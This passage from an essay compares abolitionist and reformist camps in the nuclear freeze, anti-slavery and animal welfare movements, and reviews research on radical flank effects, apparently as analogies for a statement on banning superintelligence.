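The nuclear freeze campaign became one of the largest protest movements in American history. Perhaps a million people marched in New York in June 1982, and voters that autumn approved freeze proposals in nine of the ten states that voted on them. President Ronald Reagan opposed a freeze, arguing that it would lock in Soviet advantages, and said he wanted reductions instead. His position was awkward for the abolitionists in the movement, because reductions sounded closer to their goal than a halt did.

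In May 1983 the House of Representatives passed a nuclear freeze resolution by 278 votes to 149, after amending it. One amendment made a freeze depend on reductions following within a set period, which in effect gave it an exit condition. Later that month the House also released money for testing the MX, a new ten-warhead missile of the kind the campaign wanted to stop, and a number of members voted for both. They could say that they supported a mutual freeze and that the MX would help persuade Moscow to accept one. To many activists it looked as though politicians had adopted the slogan without committing to a freeze. The Senate set the proposal aside that October.

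Activists also disagreed about what to do while there was no agreement with Moscow. Pacifist groups wanted to fight particular weapons, including the missiles that the United States was about to place in Western Europe, even if the Soviet Union did nothing in return. More cautious leaders thought that if they dropped the word "mutual", they would lose the moderate voters whose support had won the state ballots. Others wanted Congress to cut off funds for testing and deployment as long as the Soviet Union also held back.

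These quarrels began while Reagan was still firmly opposed, so victory can't have caused them. They fit the idea that agreement on a shared text weakens when someone has to turn it into law. But the movement didn't openly split, since few abolitionists campaigned against the House resolution, even after it was amended. Reagan's re-election in 1984 and his later arms talks with Mikhail Gorbachev reduced the movement's support more than the quarrels did. In 1987, the Freeze campaign merged with SANE, an older disarmament group, and Reagan and Gorbachev signed a treaty eliminating a whole class of missiles.

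## Abolitionists and reformers in the anti-slavery and animal movements

Nuclear abolitionists complain that a promise to disarm without a date lets governments keep their weapons. Elizabeth Heyrick, a Quaker pamphleteer from Leicester, made a similar complaint about slavery in 1824. She mainly criticized the leaders of her own movement, who were asking Parliament for "gradual" abolition, rather than the slaveholders. American opponents of slavery later argued over whether to join people who only wanted to stop it spreading. Animal activists still disagree about whether to campaign for bigger cages.

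### "Gradual" abolition in Britain

Parliament banned the British slave trade in 1807 but not slavery itself, and in the 1820s colonial planters still held about 800,000 people. In 1823 William Wilberforce, Thomas Clarkson, Thomas Fowell Buxton and others founded the Society for the Mitigation and Gradual Abolition of Slavery Throughout the British Dominions. The name let people who mainly wanted to stop planters flogging women join alongside people who wanted slavery to end, and the word "gradual" committed neither group to a date.

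That May, Buxton asked the House of Commons to declare that slavery should gradually end. His plan would have freed children born after a certain day but left most adults enslaved. George Canning, the foreign secretary, persuaded MPs to pass milder resolutions instead, under which slaves would become free as soon as their own well-being, the safety of the colonies and a fair regard for private property allowed. These were exit conditions for slavery, and the people who profited from it could obstruct all of them. Most of the reforms meant to prepare slaves for freedom had to pass the planter-controlled colonial assemblies, which mostly stalled.

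In *Immediate, Not Gradual Abolition*, Heyrick attacked the idea that slaves first had to become fit for freedom. If slavery had degraded them, she argued, more slavery would not repair the damage. She compared the gradualists to someone who keeps a patient in a plague hospital until he learns to enjoy fresh air. Dean Ball similarly thinks that a ban on superintelligence would prevent the research needed to lift the ban.

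She also thought that delay would wear down public anger, because people who agreed to tolerate slavery for one more year would get used to it and sink into "gradual indifference". This suited the slaveholders so well that she concluded they must have invented gradualism. She had no real evidence for that, and men like Clarkson had their own reasons for caution, including a fear of bloodshed. She answered that fear with Clarkson's own research, in which he had found no case of newly freed people abusing their freedom. She was less convincing when she blamed the 1791 violence in Saint-Domingue, now Haiti, on quarrels among the planters, because this plays down the slaves' own uprising.

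Her best argument was that moderation had gained the abolitionists nothing. Gradual emancipation made the planters just as furious as immediate emancipation did, so the abolitionists had weakened their demand without reducing the opposition to it. They had moderated it for fear of losing everything, and now risked that outcome by asking for too little.

Heyrick didn't want to wait for Parliament. She asked readers to give up West Indian sugar and claimed that slavery would end if a tenth of the British population did so. She didn't explain where the figure came from.

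Isaac Knapp, who reprinted the pamphlet in Boston in 1838, wrote that it had converted Wilberforce and the other leaders to immediate abolition. If it did, the change took time, since the society kept "gradual" in its name for six years after the pamphlet first appeared.

Women's anti-slavery societies did much to change that. Women in Birmingham founded the first in April 1825, with Heyrick among the members, and similar groups soon spread. They promoted the sugar boycott from door to door and raised money for the national society. In 1830 the Birmingham women, who were among its larger local donors, resolved to withhold their annual £50 until it gave up the word "gradual". The national society dropped the word that May. The threat was probably not the only reason, since seven years of obstruction by the colonial assemblies had also made many of the men impatient. But annual donors can set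 new conditions each year, an option that people who sign a petition lose once they have signed.

Members still disagreed over tactics after the society changed its name. In 1831 the more impatient ones set up an Agency Committee to send paid lecturers around the country, and it separated from the parent society the following year. Both groups kept campaigning for a law to abolish slavery, but a huge slave uprising in Jamaica at Christmas 1831 and the reform of Parliament in 1832 probably did more than either group to bring it about.

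Parliament passed the Slavery Abolition Act in August 1833, and it took effect a year later. The Act still ended slavery gradually. Children under six became free at once, but everyone else became an "apprentice", who had to work for a former owner without pay for up to 45 hours a week. Apprenticeship was due to end in 1838 for domestic and other non-field workers and in 1840 for field workers. The owners received £20 million in compensation and the people they had enslaved received nothing, although Heyrick had argued that any compensation should go first to the enslaved.

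Unlike Canning's resolutions, the Act set dates for ending apprenticeship. Ministers first proposed a term of twelve years, but abolitionists in Parliament got this cut to six. Planters would lose their unpaid labour on the set dates unless somebody acted to extend it, and no official had to certify that the apprentices were ready.

Joseph Sturge, a Birmingham Quaker, toured the West Indies and published evidence that magistrates were having apprentices flogged and put on treadmills. In May 1838 the Commons voted by 96 to 93 to end apprenticeship at once. The government got the vote reversed within days, but the colonial legislatures gave way under pressure and freed everyone on 1 August 1838, two years early for field workers.

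The British quarrel seems to have done the movement little harm. Both camps wanted Parliament to pass a law, and the immediatists pushed the moderates towards a stronger one, though the immediatists did not get all they had asked for.

### Stopping the spread of slavery in the United States

The American campaign for immediate abolition began to grow quickly in 1831, when William Lloyd Garrison started his newspaper, *The Liberator*, in Boston. Garrison admitted that slavery would probably end gradually whatever abolitionists asked for. He insisted on the word "immediate" because he thought abolitionists should demand what was right and leave compromise to others.

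His national society split in 1840, partly over whether women could hold office in it and partly over electoral politics. Some of those who wanted to run candidates formed the Liberty Party, which won about 7,000 votes for president that year and 62,000 in 1844. These were small totals, and by 1848 most of its members were ready to join a broader party.

The Free Soil Party, which wanted to keep slavery out of the western territories, took about a tenth of the vote in 1848. Its supporters had very different reasons. Some hated slavery and expected it to die once planters had no new land. Others wanted the land for white settlers and didn't want black people living there at all, enslaved or free. David Wilmot, the congressman whose proposal had started the dispute over the territories, openly made the second argument. The party's supporters agreed on a narrow, practical point without agreeing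 on the reasons for it, which is what Cass Sunstein calls an incompletely theorised agreement.

The Free Soilers said in their platform that they did not want Congress to interfere with slavery inside any state. In 1860 the Republicans, who had taken over most Free Soil voters, promised to respect each state's right to control its own "domestic institutions". An abolitionist who joined the Free Soilers had to concede much more than a "never" advocate who signs the 2025 statement, because a Free Soiler had to campaign on a promise to leave millions of people enslaved.

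An abolitionist could still join honestly. Most lawyers thought Congress had no power over slavery in the states, so she could read the promise as a description of the Constitution rather than approval of slavery.

Garrison's followers disagreed with the political abolitionists on roughly three points:

- **The Constitution.** Garrison thought it protected slavery, for example by requiring the return of people who escaped to free states. Anyone who voted or held office under it was helping to enforce that duty, so he refused to vote and wanted the North to leave the Union. Salmon Chase, a leading Free Soiler, thought the federal government could stop supporting slavery wherever it had authority. Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery himself, broke with Garrison in 1851 after coming to believe that the Constitution, properly read, was on the abolitionists' side.
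- **The job of an agitator.** Garrison's followers expected politicians to follow public opinion, and feared that abolitionists who needed votes would tone down what they said. Political abolitionists answered that slavery depended on laws, so somebody had to win elections and change them.
- **Partial success.** If slavery stayed out of Kansas, northerners might feel that they had done their duty. Or, as Chase hoped, planters with nowhere to expand might eventually have to give slavery up.

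The division between abolitionists and reformers was not rigid. In 1856 Garrison wrote that if he could vote in good conscience, he would choose the Republican, John Frémont. Douglass began that year backing a tiny party of radical abolitionists but later supported Frémont.

Abraham Lincoln won the presidency in 1860 with about 40% of the vote, a share that no party campaigning for immediate abolition could have come near. Seven southern states left the Union before he took office. To win them back, Congress approved a constitutional amendment that would have permanently barred it from abolishing slavery in the states, and some Republicans voted for it. The states never ratified it, but those votes show that the Republican coalition had agreed on little beyond keeping slavery out of the territories. Abolition came through the war and the hundreds of thousands of enslaved people who fled to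 the Union army, making it hard to keep the old promise to leave slavery alone in the states.

After that, the immediatists split. In 1865 Garrison wanted to close the American Anti-Slavery Society because he believed its work was done. Wendell Phillips, his closest ally for decades, argued that freed people also needed the vote. Most members sided with Phillips, and the society continued until 1870. This is an example of a coalition splitting when one member claims the agreed condition has been met.

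### Francione's case against animal welfare reform

Heyrick also campaigned against bull-baiting. Some modern animal activists have taken the name "abolitionist" from her side of the slavery dispute, and they think people should stop using animals altogether. Welfare reformers want people to treat the animals they use better, although many would also like the use to end one day. The difference resembles the one between "never" and "not yet". A reformer may refuse eggs until hens live decently, whereas an abolitionist would refuse them however well the hens lived.

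The best-known abolitionist is Gary Francione, an American law professor. He called his 1996 book *Rain Without Thunder*, after a speech in which Douglass mocked people who want freedom without a struggle. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. The law treats animals as property, so welfare laws mostly forbid only the suffering that is no use to their owners.
2. Companies therefore accept reforms mainly when these cost little or save money, for example by reducing injuries that spoil the meat.
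3. When campaigners praise such reforms, customers feel better about buying animal products.
4. After some two centuries of welfare laws, people use more animals than ever.
5. Activists have limited time and money, and should spend them persuading people to become vegan.

Death-penalty abolitionists who fear that better trials make executions look legitimate share the worry in step 3. In the book, Francione does accept partial bans that end an essential part of an industry, as long as campaigners don't propose a kinder form of exploitation to replace it. A ban on cages that leaves hens in crowded barns would generally fail this test.

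Robert Garner, a British political theorist who debated Francione in a 2010 book they wrote together, supports reforms because they reduce animal suffering. He also doubts that animals' status as property is the main obstacle, since governments already restrict what people do with their property. Other reformers add that better conditions raise prices, so people buy fewer animal products, and that campaigns about cages make people think about the hens.

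Step 4 is the weakest part of Francione's case. Animal farming has grown mostly because the population has grown and many people have become richer, and it might have grown even faster without the reforms. Step 3 can be tested, and one piece of evidence counts against it. In 2011, the economists Glynn Tonsor and Nicole Olynk found that more American news coverage of farm animal welfare was associated with slightly lower demand for pork and poultry. However, they studied news stories, many of them about cruelty, rather than labels that tell shoppers the problem has been solved.

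The hardest argument for abolitionists to answer is that opposing a cage ban means accepting more suffering for hens alive now, for the sake of an end to farming that may never come. Francione can reply that reformers are also taking a risk, because a movement that makes eggs respectable may cause far more hens to suffer later.

### Hens and cages in California

In 2008, about 95% of American laying hens lived in cages, each typically with less floor space than a sheet of printer paper. That November, Californians voted on Proposition 2, which the Humane Society of the United States (now Humane World for Animals) and Farm Sanctuary had put on the ballot. Farm Sanctuary promotes veganism, so people who wanted to end animal farming worked alongside people who wanted to make it kinder. Francione opposed the measure. It passed with about 63% of the vote and took effect in 2015.

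The wording required farmers to give hens room to lie down, stand up, turn around and fully extend their limbs, without mentioning cages. Campaigners read it as a ban on cages, but an egg company built larger cages and argued that they complied. State food-safety rules later allowed 116 square inches per hen, less than a square foot, and many farmers kept their cages and put fewer birds in them. Voters had passed the open wording, but the drafters' reading of it only partly prevailed.

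The worst split came in 2011, when the Humane Society made a deal with United Egg Producers, the industry group it had been fighting. The Humane Society agreed to drop planned ballot measures in two other states, and in return the egg farmers would support a federal law nearly doubling each hen's space over up to 18 years. The law would have kept hens in cages and overridden stricter state rules. The Humane Farming Association and other animal groups lobbied against it. So did beef and pork producers, who feared that Congress would regulate them next. Congress never passed the bill, and the deal lapsed in 2014.

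The coalition split after one camp found a better partner, which is one of the events likely to split a coalition of this kind. The egg industry was still strong at the time.

The Humane Society went back to the voters in 2018 with Proposition 12, which required cage-free housing by 2022 and defined it in detail. The Humane Farming Association also opposed this measure, partly because it allowed cages for a few more years. Proposition 12 won about 63% of the vote, and the US Supreme Court upheld it in 2023.

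By 2024 about 40% of American hens lived outside cages, partly because other states had passed similar laws and campaigners had won promises from supermarkets and restaurants. That is a large change for well over 100 million birds, though many of them live in crowded barns. Americans were also eating more eggs per person than in 2008. Francione can cite that increase as evidence that the reforms did not reduce the use of hens, but no one can know how many eggs people would have eaten without the campaign.

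### Do radicals help moderates?

The disputes so far were about whether moderate reforms help or hurt the radical cause. Sociologists have more often studied the reverse, the radical flank effect, in which a movement's radical wing raises or lowers support for its moderate wing. Radicals may make the moderates look reasonable by comparison, or may discredit the whole movement. In *Radical Flank Effects*, Haines counts a group as radical if outsiders see its aims, language or tactics as less legitimate. This definition matters here because "never" and "not yet" advocates who sign the same text may differ only in their aims.

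Herbert Haines, an American sociologist, tested the idea on the civil rights movement in a 1988 book. He compared the outside income of seven organisations between 1952 and 1970, from the moderate National Urban League to the radical Student Nonviolent Coordinating Committee. Morgan (1990) reports in *An Imperfect Assessment of Movement Flank Actions* that the moderate groups' income generally rose from 1957, while the two most radical groups' income fell after 1965. Haines concluded that the radicals had helped increase the moderates' income. He also pointed out that Congress met long-standing moderate demands during a period of racial crisis, when it passed the main civil rights laws of 1964 and 1965.

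The evidence is weaker than the conclusion suggests. Morgan notes that 46% of the income figures were estimated or missing, and that Haines had no income data for the Black Panthers or the Black Muslims, two of the radical groups he discusses. White donors might also have given more to the moderates simply because they had come to support civil rights. The radical groups differed from the moderates in both aims and tactics, so the figures can't separate the effect of radical aims from the effect of radical tactics.

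#### Aims and tactics tested separately

Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, tested radical aims and radical tactics separately. They recruited 1,116 Americans online for a study of the animal movement and 1,656 for a study of the climate movement. Each person read about one activist group and then about a second, moderate group. The researchers randomly gave the first group radical or moderate aims and radical or moderate tactics, and kept the description of the second group the same.

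The animal study happens to test the dispute between Francione and the reformers. In the radical version, the first group wanted to "completely end human consumption of animals". In the moderate version, it wanted better conditions on factory farms and encouraged people to eat less meat. The group's radical tactics included blocking the entrance to meat companies' offices and dousing delivery trucks in blood and entrails. Its moderate tactics were marches and teach-ins.

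The table gives average support for the moderate group. The figures for aims are simple averages of the results reported for each version.

| Study | First group used radical tactics | First group used moderate tactics | First group had radical aims | First group had moderate aims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals (7-point scale) | 5.25 | 5.01 | 5.15 | 5.11 |
| Climate (100-point scale) | 73.2 | 69.3 | 71.5 | 71.0 |

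Radical tactics raised support for the moderates in both studies, but only by about 0.14 standard deviations. If you picked at random one person who had read about radical tactics and one who hadn't, the first would be the stronger supporter of the moderates about 54% of the time. The effect was similar for Democrats, Republicans and independents.

Radical aims made no measurable difference to support for the moderates. In the animal study, they led people to identify somewhat more with the moderate group, but this did not happen in the larger climate study. Simpson and colleagues suspect that outsiders judge a group more by its actions than by its stated aims.

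Radical aims did reduce support for the group that held them. In the animal study, support for the first group fell from 4.46 to 2.53 when it wanted to end all use of animals, about twice the fall that radical tactics caused. These experiments therefore give little support to a "never" advocate's hope that her bolder demand will make a conditional ban look sensible. She loses popularity, and her partners don't gain from it. But the same results should reassure "not yet" advocates who worry that associating with people like her will put the public off.

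The researchers warn that their design favours a helpful effect, because participants read about the two groups in quick succession and could easily compare them. In real life, a person might hear about the radicals and the moderates months apart, and remember only a general dislike of activists.

#### Newer studies

Later research, nearly all of it about tactics, has produced mixed results. In *The Radical Flank*, Dasch, Bellm and colleagues showed invented news reports about environmental protests to 485 people in Britain and 455 in the United States. Radicals increased support for the moderates in the British experiment, but in the American one, according to Faunalytics' *The Influence Of Radical Flanks On Social Movement Support*, the moderates' gain was not statistically significant. *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement* reports that after people read about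 extreme protests, a moderate climate group gained no support and support for climate policies was lower.

Surveys around real protests are rarer. *Radical Climate Protests Linked to Increases in Public Support for Moderate Organizations* (Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues, 2024) found that support for Friends of the Earth rose in Britain after Just Stop Oil, a much more disruptive group, blocked a motorway. *Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil’s civil disobedience* (Berglund, Davis and Finnerty, 2026) describes the survey evidence for such effects as very small. The paper's own study found that Just Stop Oil had not turned the public against climate policy, though the group's effect on support for the climate movement was less clear.

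In Germany the effect depended on the audience. Mayrhofer, Fassnacht and colleagues (2026), in *Radical climate protests shaped portrayals of moderate activists and reader attitudes*, used a language model to classify 2,376 news articles and about 225,000 reader comments. After a month with more coverage of Last Generation, which blocked roads, journalists wrote more favourably about the moderate Fridays for Future, as did commenters on left-leaning news sites. Commenters on right-leaning sites became more hostile to Fridays for Future. None of these patterns lasted over longer periods.

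Whether moderates distance themselves from radicals also seems to matter. In an experiment with 1,407 Austrian adults, a radical climate group increased support for a moderate one only when the moderates dissociated themselves from the radicals' actions, not when they endorsed them. Signing the same statement is closer to endorsement. Signatories may gain from looking numerous and varied, as those in 2025 hoped to, but they probably can't also expect to gain from the contrast between moderates and radicals.
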